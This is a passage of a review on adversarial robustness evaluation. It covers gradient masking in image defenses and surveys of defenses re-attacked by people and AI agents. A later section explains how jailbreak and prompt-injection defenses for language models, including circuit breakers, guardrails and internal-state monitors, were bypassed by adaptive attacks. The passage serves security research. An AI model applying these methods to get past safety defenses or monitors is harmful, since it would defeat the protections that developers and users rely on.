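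The argument holds only if the network estimates these probabilities correctly, even on inputs an attacker has chosen to mislead it, and if the classifier labels natural images correctly. The classifier in Du and colleagues' tests misclassified about 5% of ordinary photographs, and an attacker might steer the purifier toward such images.

Liu and colleagues attribute the robustness mainly to randomness. A version of DiffPure that adds noise throughout the process lost most of its robustness when they gave the attacker every random number the defense would use, but kept a significant part when the attacker knew only the initial noise. Another version adds no noise in the reverse process, and an attacker who knew the initial noise defeated it almost completely.

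These experiments show that purification with any one fixed set of noise is easy to break. But an attacker normally can't know the noise in advance, so the experiments don't show that the protection is an illusion. A perturbation that works for one draw of noise may fail on the next, as with the two one-pixel classifiers that no single change could fool. Liu and colleagues observe that averaged gradients point away from the most effective direction for a known draw. This isn't masking, because the attacker needs a direction that works across many draws.

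The adjoint method probably exaggerated how much the noise in the reverse process helps. Using adjoint gradients, Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 70.64% for their random reverse process and 39.86% for a deterministic one. Liu and colleagues used ordinary backpropagation with ten draws in a similar comparison and found 47.27% and 42.19%. In Lee and Kim's tests, the random version scored 44.77% and the deterministic one 37.15% at the usual noise level, but the random version did slightly worse with twice as many noising steps. The advantage of the random process thus shrank from 31 points to 8 or less, although the later studies used somewhat different diffusion models.

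Kassis and colleagues go furthest and argue that purification has no sound theoretical basis. They present a theorem that an adaptive attack takes control of the purifier and makes it generate adversarial images. In the proof, they write the attacker's goal as the chance of a wrong label, averaged over all the noise the defense might add. They then show that averaging gradients over more runs estimates the gradient of that goal more accurately.

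This is the usual justification for EOT, applied to a diffusion model. It establishes that the attack has the right target, but not that the attack reaches it or that an adversarial example exists within the budget. The theorem would hold equally well for a perfect purifier that always returned the clean image. The gradient would then be zero, and the attack would never move. (The theorem also describes the network's weights as changing with the input, but the weights stay fixed and only the images passing through them change.)

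The proof assumes smooth functions and a large number of draws. DiffPure's diffusion network uses smooth units, so the first assumption is reasonable for the purifier. It fails for the original 1,500-step energy-based defense, whose network is piecewise linear, and averaging more gradients doesn't help there. The second assumption is only roughly true of an attack with ten draws. The theorem removes one argument for robustness, that an attacker can't influence a purifier that only produces natural images. The evidence that DiffPure is actually vulnerable comes from the experiments.

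### Whether averaging misleads the attack

DiffHammer argues that the standard attack is weak even with correct gradients. According to the paper, some of a purifier's random paths are vulnerable to a shared perturbation and others aren't. Gradients from the resistant paths pull the average in unhelpful directions, so the attacker should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Averaging can mislead the attack in principle, because the perturbation with the highest average loss isn't always the one that fools the most runs.

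Kassis and colleagues reply that the paths don't fall into fixed groups, because a good attack can make a resistant path vulnerable. In DiffHammer's original tests, its attack left DiffPure with 22.66% accuracy under the all-ten rule, compared with 36.91% for the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues reran both attacks with corrected gradients.

| Defense and rule | Ordinary attack | DiffHammer |
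|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, all 10 runs right | 17.19% | 10.16% |
| DiffPure, majority of 10 right | 39.45% | 38.28% |
| GDMP, all 10 runs right | 7.03% | 7.81% |
| GDMP, majority of 10 right | 16.80% | 25.39% |

They conclude that DiffHammer has no advantage and sometimes does harm, and dismiss the differences under the all-ten rule as random variation. That explanation is less convincing for DiffPure, where the gap is 18 of 256 images, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. An attack that concentrates on vulnerable paths should be better at causing one error than at making a majority of predictions wrong, and the DiffPure results fit that pattern. On GDMP, the ordinary attack was as good or better under both rules. Most of DiffHammer's original advantage therefore seems to have come from comparing it with an ordinary attack that used a faulty gradient.

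DiffAttack's extra losses did not consistently improve on the ordinary attack. With corrected gradients, DiffAttack matched the ordinary attack on DiffPure under a majority vote and beat it by about two points on GDMP. On ImageNet, it was weaker, leaving a transformer classifier protected by DiffPure with 42.21% accuracy, compared with 32.81% under the ordinary attack.

### What robustness remains

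DiffPure's 40% to 48% accuracy under exact gradients and voting is a substantial improvement over an ordinary classifier, which has close to zero accuracy at 8/255, but it is well below what adversarial training achieves. Lee and Kim measured 66.01% under PGD for an adversarially trained network of the size they used with DiffPure. DiffPure is also slow. Nie and colleagues measured 10.56 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image with purification and 0.055 seconds without it.

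Robust accuracy on ImageNet is lower, at a budget of 4/255. Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% for a 50-layer network and 44.39% for a wider version. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and measured 22% and 34% in tests on 100 images, with 50 runs per image. Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69% for the wider network under a majority vote of eight.

Purification doesn't seem to make an already robust classifier more robust. Nie and colleagues had found that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network worked better than either defense alone. Lee and Kim attacked with the surrogate gradient and found that adding a purifier made such networks less robust. One network's accuracy under attack was 69.03% by itself, 58.24% behind a purifier with the usual amount of noise, and 52.97% with twice as many noising steps. Realistic compression had the same effect on robust ImageNet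 classifiers.

Changes to the defense can recover some of the lost robustness. Lee and Kim purified each image eight times, starting with little noise and increasing it, and averaged ten runs. This raised robust accuracy to 55.82%, still below adversarial training. Their strongest attack on this defense used surrogate gradients, which had overestimated DiffPure's robustness by several points, so an attack with exact gradients would probably lower the figure. Liu and colleagues instead trained the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations and reported consistent gains, but their attack code may have had the faults that Kassis and colleagues describe.

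DiffPure does better against perturbations with a small total length. With that length limited to 0.5, it kept 77.65% accuracy against Du and colleagues' attack with exact gradients and 50 runs. This limit is less than a third of the length that 8/255 allows on a small color image. The energy-based defense with smooth units kept 41.76% accuracy under the same limit, compared with 6.08% at 8/255.

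Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads smooth changes across neighboring pixels, because the noise in purification easily drowns out fine patterns. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3% even under a majority vote of 128 runs, and to 0.78% when they combined DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier. The attack uses a score meant to imitate human vision to limit how different the image looks, but it doesn't limit the change to each pixel. The results therefore show that DiffPure is fragile against a wider class of changes, but not how much of its remaining accuracy at 8/255 would survive a stronger attack within that per-pixel limit.

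## Surveys of many defenses: how often masking explains reported robustness

The re-attacks described so far can't show how common masking is, because researchers tend to re-attack the defenses they already suspect. Estimating how often it occurs requires choosing a list of defenses first, then attacking every one and reporting every result. Three large surveys appeared between 2018 and 2020. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to carry out the attacks in *AutoAdvExBench*.

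| Survey | How it chose defenses | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Everything at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | 9 defenses | 7 relied on obfuscated gradients |
| *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | By hand, one for each idea, from three conferences | 13 defenses | All 13 were weaker than reported |
| Croce and Hein | Recent papers whose models they could get or retrain | 49 deterministic models | 13 fell by more than 10 points |
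| Carlini and colleagues | A search of 612,495 papers for varied defenses with working code | 51 implementations | The best single agent broke 11 |

Only the first row counts masking. The others count defenses that did worse than reported or that an attacker broke, for whatever reason.

### Seven of nine

Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, excluding two that came with formal proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their reported accuracy held up.

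The list covers a whole conference, so nobody could have selected easy targets for it. But it includes only nine defenses, and if they were a random sample from their period, the true share relying on obfuscated gradients could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

An attack can also break a defense that relies on masking, without ever repairing the gradient. One of the seven, LID, detects adversarial examples by measuring how far an input is from its nearest neighbors inside the network. Its designers tried to evade it with gradient descent and failed every time, because the nearest neighbors change as the input moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and computed images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images. LID's designers said they hadn't meant it as a defense, and without it the count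 would be six of eight.

### Thirteen defenses with different faults

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested whether this had fixed the problem. The researchers picked thirteen defenses, keeping only one where two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, and reported results for every defense they picked. Their attacks weakened all thirteen, including asymmetrical adversarial training, which they had expected to survive.

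The paper doesn't count the causes, but it describes each case in enough detail to sort them roughly:

| Main fault in the original evaluation | Defenses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masked gradient | k-winners-take-all, error-correcting codes, ME-Net | Error-correcting codes fell from 57% accuracy to under 5% |
| Masking or a poor attack, depending on the definition | Max-Mahalanobis loss, Mixup inference | Max-Mahalanobis fell from 24% to under 0.5% |
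| A loss that didn't match the attacker's goal | Two detectors based on random noise, generative classifiers, asymmetrical adversarial training | One version of asymmetrical training fell from 55% to 37% |
| An attack that ignored the defense | Sparse Fourier transform | Fooling it took a median of 14.8 changed pixels, against 15 with no defense |
| Too few steps, and too small | Ensemble diversity | Fell from 48% to 0% |
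| A probable bug in the attack code | Temporal dependency, for speech | Fooling it took a change of 46 units, against 41 with no defense |
| Unclear | EMPIR | Fell from 13.5% to 1.5%, even with a smaller budget |

Masking was therefore the main fault in three to five of the thirteen evaluations. The researchers avoided picking several defenses with the same weakness, so this count doesn't show that masking had become rarer since 2018.

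The ensemble diversity case shows how an ordinary weak attack can make a defense look more robust than it is, just as masking does. The designers had run PGD for ten steps. Stronger attacks broke the defense without any repair to its gradients. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one that starts from misclassified images lowered it to zero.

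The second row is harder to classify. The Max-Mahalanobis defense gives one class a score near 0 and the others scores near −200, which looks like the saturation in the earlier calculations. But dividing the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. A new loss, based on the distances the classifier uses to choose a label, broke the defense. Mixup inference blends each input with randomly chosen images. Its designers had averaged the finished perturbations from several failed attacks, when they should have attacked the whole random process at each step. The corrected attack lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the network's 42.5% without the defense.

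### AutoAttack on 49 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on every deterministic model. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The median drop was about four points, so the typical evaluation slightly overstated robustness. But accuracy fell by more than ten points for 13 models, and by more than thirty for eight of those.

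Their separate figures for each attack give some idea of what went wrong with the 13:

- **Weak attacks.** For four models, step-adjusting PGD with ordinary cross-entropy was enough to reduce accuracy to about 8% or less. The gradient worked, so the original attacks had probably been too weak.
- **The loss.** For eight, cross-entropy left accuracy at least 13 points higher than the DLR loss aimed at each wrong class in turn.
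- **The gradient itself.** For k-winners-take-all, random search did much better than any gradient attack.

Whether the middle group counts as masking depends on the definition. The gradient of the attack's loss did little to help find adversarial examples, but the scores still had usable gradients. Targeting specific wrong classes also made the attack stronger. On adversarial interpolation, accuracy was 71.40% under attack with the cross-entropy loss, 49.40% with the DLR loss, and 37.54% when the DLR attack targeted each wrong class.

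On this reading, masking explains between one and nine of the 13 large drops, or 2% to 18% of all the models. If this were the only evidence, I would treat that as a low estimate. AutoAttack can't expose masking that defeats all four of its attacks, and some of the smaller drops may also involve masking.

Random search beat all three gradient attacks on nine models, eight of them digit classifiers. This is a standard warning sign of gradient masking, but it doesn't mean that the robustness is fake. One of the eight digit classifiers has a proven worst-case accuracy of at least 93.32%. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88%, so that attack overestimated the model's robustness by at most 1.6 points.

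Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized defenses, averaging 20 gradients per step in some of them, and accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven. Six of the nine tests, including five of the seven with large drops, involved versions of a single defense, JEM, in which randomness has little influence. Croce and Hein attacked its non-random version and reused the results on the others, so those five drops provide almost no evidence about noisy gradients.

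### What a standard suite misses

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, so they can fail together, and the fourth, a random search, has a limited number of queries. The k-winners-take-all defense exposes both limits. It keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps whenever a small change to the input alters which outputs are largest. In the opening example of AutoAttack, this defense kept 18.50% accuracy. Croce and Hein reduced its accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images using only random search with more queries and restarts. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* averaged gradients over 20,000 random nearby points and reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same defense.

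That paper argues that no automated tool can evaluate every defense, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples. Where it can be applied, it can still greatly overestimate robustness. On the random ensemble with denoising front ends described earlier, a transfer attack lowered accuracy more than 70 points further than AutoAttack's methods did.

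These errors matter more on a leaderboard than in a single paper. RobustBench ranks more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). If AutoAttack badly overestimated the robustness of only 2% of them, those two or three models would tend to sit near the top, because models are ranked by measured accuracy even when it is inflated. Researchers who built on the top models would then copy their gradient masking.

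RobustBench's rule against randomized models excludes cases like the ensemble above. The leaderboard also lists each model's best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure, but this helps only if someone has run a stronger attack on that model.

In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) proposes screening models for masking before running the full suite. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the screen flagged on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard did mask their gradients. This figure does not measure what share of leaderboard models mask their gradients or how many of them the screen missed. The screen uses FOSC, the measure of unused slope from the TRADES experiments, which by itself misses gradients that are exactly zero.

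### AI agents as attackers

Carlini and colleagues drew on the widest pool, narrowing 612,495 papers to 211 that proposed clearly different defenses and came with code. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the defenses from only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 implementations. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, so nobody knows whether the other 165 papers' claims would hold up.

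An agent broke a defense if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unaltered images. The best single agent in the first version of the study, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to complete four stages:

| Stage | Defenses that got this far, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Fool it with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Break it with a many-step attack | 11 |

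Of the 31 defenses the agent could run, 20 survived, nearly always because the agent had no gradient or a useless one. When it encountered obfuscated gradients at the last stage, it never found a way around them. But the 20 survivors aren't a count of masked defenses, because the agent sometimes created the problem itself. In one case it replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient unrelated to the defense.

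Surviving an attack doesn't show that a defense is robust either, and some defenses should survive. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network from 87.14% to 44.04%. That is just over half the original accuracy, so even this attack wouldn't have counted as a break.

The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a combination of agents broke 37% of these real defenses, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%. The combination also broke 87% of a separate set of 24 defenses that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from messy research code rather than the defenses. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents could do.

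### The selection problem

A tally of published re-attacks would exaggerate how often defenses fail. Suppose 30 of 100 defenses have badly inflated results. Researchers re-attack 20 of those 30 because something looks odd, but only 10 of the 70 sound ones. They publish all 20 successful attacks and one of the 10 failed attacks. A reader would then find that 20 of 21 published re-attacks succeeded, or 95%, when only 30% of the defenses have badly inflated results.

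Fixing the list in advance removes much of this bias, but not all. A survey that broke only one defense out of nine might never have become a paper. Croce and Hein could test only the models they could get or rebuild, and several designers didn't reply or had nothing to send. Designers who doubt their own results may be less willing to share a model, which would make the surveyed defenses look better than the rest.

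Some successful attacks go unpublished too. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely see breaking one defense as a contribution, so attack papers usually look for a fault that many defenses share. Published attacks therefore favor masking over one-off bugs, because a new way to repair gradients can break a whole group of defenses. Automated attacks could reduce both biases. The agents in the first version of the study cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, which is cheap enough to run them on every defense with working code and record both failures and successes.

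## Language model safety defenses and inflated robustness claims

Researchers have used stronger attacks to overturn many developers' claims that their language models resist attack, as they did for image classifiers. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user, such as an email or web page. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, so a low rate suggests a robust model.

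Attacks on language model defenses have no perturbation budget, because the attacker can write almost anything. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this undermines a common test for masking, which checks whether an unlimited attack always succeeds. Automated text attacks often fail without any limit, even on models with no added defense, where the gradient is already a poor guide.

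### Jumping between tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding $e$ but can't take a small step along it. They have to replace the whole token with another one, whose embedding $e'$ may be far away. The gradient gives only a linear estimate of what the jump will do:

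$$L(e') - L(e) \approx \nabla L(e) \cdot (e' - e)$$

Suppose that an embedding has just two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that the current token is at (0, 0), and that the loss in this region is

$$L(a, b) = 5 - a + a^2 + 0.5b - b^2$$

The gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, 0.5). The attacker wants to lower the loss and has three candidate tokens.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
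|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | −2 | +2 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| C | (0, 2) | +1 | −3 |

The estimate ranks the candidates in exactly the wrong order, although the gradient is correct. A short step to (0.1, −0.05) would lower the loss by 0.118, close to the 0.125 that the gradient predicts. An attacker could take that step if the input were an image, but no token has that embedding.

GCG, a widely used attack on text, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then computes the exact loss for each one. In the example, a shortlist of two would contain A and B, so the attack would choose B and never try C. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) count 256,000 forward passes through the model in a standard GCG run, and only 500 backward passes to compute gradients, in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*.

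GCG doesn't seem to need an exact gradient to shortlist candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaced the gradient with a prediction based on the model's internal values, and the attack succeeded about as often. The paper also tried random text, to confirm that the attack did more than disturb the prompt. But that comparison involved no search, so it doesn't show how well GCG would do if it chose candidates at random and checked their exact loss.

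### A set reply as a stand-in for harm

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label changes, and the loss measures how close the model is to changing it. No such formula exists for harmful text, and a model can word the same harmful answer in many ways. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the GCG attack, therefore used a proxy, the probability that the model's reply opens with a set phrase agreeing to the request. GCG raises this probability on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will usually comply.

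The stand-in can rank prompts wrongly even if the attacker computes it perfectly. Suppose the set reply has ten tokens, the first of which is an agreeing word. After prompt P, the model gives the first token a probability of 1% and each later token 99%. After prompt Q, it gives every token 60%. The average loss per token is 0.47 for P and 0.51 for Q, so the attack prefers P. But the model would start with the agreeing word only 1% of the time after P, compared with 60% after Q, and once it had started that way, it could comply in its own words.

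*AmpleGCG* (2024) found this pattern in a real attack on Llama 2. Some texts with a low loss failed because the loss on the response's first token was still high, so the model tended to open with a refusal. Many texts with a higher loss succeeded. Texts with a lower loss were still more likely to succeed overall, and *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) likewise found that successful attempts had lower losses on average than failed ones.

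Some models are also less likely than others to give the fixed agreeing reply that an attack aims for, even when they have no reason to refuse. Beyer and colleagues measured the loss on a typical agreeing reply to a harmless request and found that it was extremely high for several models with extra safety training. If an attack can't make such a model produce that reply, this is little evidence that the model wouldn't comply in a different way.

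A small mistake in the set reply can make a model look much more robust than it is. Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token that readers never see. GCG succeeded on 91% of requests after 250 steps when Beyer and colleagues included this token in the set reply, but on only 63% when they left it out.

### Text attacks that missed known answers

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how often the text attacks of the time missed adversarial inputs. They first tried two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output. Neither succeeded more than 8% of the time, even when it could choose 30 tokens. This could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

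To find out, they built tests with known answers for GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They placed up to a million different token sequences before a passage from Wikipedia and recorded what the model produced next. They then picked outputs that occurred about once in a million tries and tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced them, as the brute-force search already had.

| Attack | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
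|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The attacks' failure on Vicuna was therefore almost no evidence of robustness. The tests used harmless target words and a model without safety training, so they can't show how many harmful replies the attacks missed on Vicuna itself.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images, including Mini GPT-4, which feeds its images into Vicuna. They ran PGD on the pixels with the same goal of a harmful opening, and it succeeded every time within 500 steps. Since the goal was the same, the more likely reason the text attacks failed is that tokens are discrete. However, an image can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, so this success didn't prove that equally effective texts exist. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that they do, and GCG's 91% success rate on Llama 2, reported a month later,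 supports the conjecture.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest another test with a known answer. A developer would train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a preset trigger, then check whether an attack can extract the key. The developer would need to choose carefully how hard the trigger is to find, because a trigger can exist and still be practically impossible to find, as with the signature backdoors described earlier.

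### How defenses add to the problem

Safety defenses can make these weak gradients even less useful, through mechanisms that also appear in image defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model rates as too improbable | A yes-or-no step with no slope, like rounding |
| Paraphrasing | Has a model reword the prompt before answering it | A step with no slope, often combined with randomness |
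| SmoothLLM | Makes random character edits to several copies of the prompt and takes a vote | Randomness |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model so that its internal processing breaks down when harmful content appears | A learned change to the loss surface |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Rounds weights and internal values to save memory | Rounding |

The guardrail survey *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 versions of such external defenses around Llama 3, running nine attacks on each. The table shows attack success rates for three of them. WildGuard is a separate model that classifies prompts as safe or harmful.

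| Attack | No guardrail | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 13% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| TAP, with prompts written by a model | 13% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| LLM-Fuzzer, with prompts varied by a model | 49% | 48% | 50% | 0% |
| ActorAttack, a fixed set of conversations | 22.7% | 22.7% | 89.3% | 15.0% |
| X-Teaming, an adaptive conversation | 91% | 96% | 85% | 96% |
| Average of all nine attacks | 23.7% | 23.9% | 30.3% | 14.3% |

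SmoothLLM stopped most GCG attacks but had almost no effect on prompts written by another model. GCG produces strings of odd characters that stop working after a few random edits, while an ordinary sentence with some typos keeps its meaning. An evaluator who tested SmoothLLM only with GCG would greatly overestimate its robustness.

The GCG result doesn't directly measure masking, because Wang and colleagues computed the GCG texts on Llama 3 without a guardrail and then reused them. They didn't optimize the attack against SmoothLLM's randomness. Early tests of image transformations had the same flaw. SmoothLLM's poor average is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from ActorAttack. Across the other eight attacks, the average was 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% without it.

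X-Teaming, which adapts its conversation to the model's replies, succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 guardrails. It had succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail, so most of them gave no measurable protection against it. Gradient Cuff reduced its success rate the most, to 64%, but also blocked 8.3% of ordinary requests, the highest rate on that test. Adapting to the defense isn't always enough to beat it, since LLM-Fuzzer also generated new prompts for each guardrail but never got past WildGuard.

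*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested its defense against a wide range of attacks. One attack changed the embeddings directly, which avoids the difficulty of optimizing over discrete tokens. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) improved this attack in two stages.

| Attack on the embeddings | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
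|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, checking 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The new optimizer uses only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, so the gradient's size no longer matters. The new starting point fixed a problem with the stand-in loss, which had led models to produce the set reply and then fill the rest of the answer with meaningless repetition. The two changes share a row, so their separate effects are unknown. The last row uses a more generous rule for success, which gave the attack 20 chances per request.

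The attack refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand attacks on the embeddings. But it also succeeded every time on three ordinary models, so it is too strong to show whether circuit breakers help against weaker attackers, such as someone who can only send text to a model and can't change its embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the attack mainly as a sanity check.

Gradients can work well against such defenses if the attacker's goal takes the defense into account. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack by Bailey and colleagues on leading defenses that monitor a model's internal state. The attack used gradients to seek a harmful reply and a normal-looking internal state at once, and it consistently got past the monitors.

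R2D2's developers trained the model on adversarial texts from a single attack, GCG. According to Beyer and colleagues, it also resists other attacks that try to elicit a fixed reply but remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt. Image classifiers trained on a single weak attack failed in much the same way.

The warning in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* about vanishing gradients at low precision applies mainly to rounded internal values. Rounded weights don't block the gradient by themselves, because they stay constant while an attacker changes the prompt. When Beyer and colleagues switched Llama 3.1 to 8-bit precision and changed nothing else, GCG's success rate fell from 77% to 71%. With 100 requests, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

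### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In the broadest re-evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense and gave it a large computing budget. Some attacks used reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes prompts and learns from the results. Others used a search that repeatedly varies the most promising prompts.

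| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts harmful internal states | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
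| StruQ | Trains on examples of prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on examples of prompt injection | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect malicious text | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects malicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed every time |
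| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The defenders mostly tested against lists of old attack prompts or used general-purpose attacks not tailored to the defense.

On MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% with it, so that knowledge accounts for part of the increase. For the other defenses, the new attacks differed from the old ones in several ways, including their computing budget, so the figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

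Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The search therefore missed successful attacks in nearly a third of the scenarios. This doesn't show that a typical person beats the search, because hundreds of people made far more varied attempts than one program.

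The results show that near-zero success rates on fixed lists of attacks are poor evidence of robustness. They can't show what share of all defenses would fail because the 12 defenses, though they cover a range of techniques, aren't a random sample.

### Counting successes

Evaluations of language models can also underestimate robustness, because another model usually judges whether a reply is harmful.

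Repeated tries help an attacker against a language model, as they do against randomized image defenses. A model that gives a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 independent replies. Many evaluators request only the model's most probable reply, so they would probably miss the harmful ones. But if every reply is harmless and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them, an evaluator who requests 100 replies has the same 63% chance of wrongly recording a successful attack.

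Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found that the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. An attack that optimizes its prompts against a judge can also end up fooling the judge instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand, so faulty judging is unlikely to explain their results.

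### Re-evaluations in 2026

Later studies confirm that testing with fixed attacks understates the danger, but their estimates of how much differ. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defenses. With adaptive attacks, the average of the highest success rates rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model, Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 points on another, Llama 3.1 8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defenses that had done best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

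Nasr and colleagues had reached attack success rates of 96% against MetaSecAlign and 95% against MELON. The studies used different models and setups, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that even an adaptive attack can be weak.

Defenses outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with an attacking model that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

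A filter that only allows or blocks gives an attacker little feedback for improving an attack, so 15,000 failed attempts alone wouldn't rule out a successful one. A better reason for confidence is that a developer can read the filter's code and work out what it blocks. That is much easier when the filter protects a known secret than when it must block harmful content in general, which a program can't recognize from a list of strings.

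*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defense that controls an AI agent's actions from outside the model. Over three runs, fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the fixed attacks, so adaptive attacks should succeed at least as often. The lower adaptive rate is therefore probably due to chance or a weak adaptive attack.

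Developers have similarly overstated how well models resist fine-tuning, where the attacker follows gradients over the model's weights instead of its input. Nasr and colleagues list unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, among the areas where stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defenses.

### Whether to call it gradient masking

Researchers could reasonably describe many of these cases as gradient masking. The original definition requires only that a model lack useful gradients, and later definitions don't require the designer to have intended this. Athalye and colleagues count a gradient as shattered if following it doesn't lead to the highest loss overall, even when every operation is differentiable. Language models fit this description because people and searches find harmful replies that gradient attacks often miss.

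The term is also useful as a warning, because someone who knows the history of image defenses will recognize a failed GCG attack as weak evidence of robustness and try a different method.

But a defense can mask a gradient only if the gradient would be useful without the defense. Text gradients are unreliable even on undefended models, because tokens are discrete and the loss only approximates the attacker's goal. In the three-token example, the gradient was correct and the model had no defense. Many of the inflated claims also came from testing on fixed lists of prompts, which uses no gradients, so bad gradients can't explain those claims.

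The results for RPO are especially hard to attribute to gradient masking. Nasr and colleagues attacked it with gradients and with reinforcement learning, and succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. The gradient was evidently usable, and the original evaluation had underused it. They nonetheless call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" in general, and recommend methods that work on the text directly.

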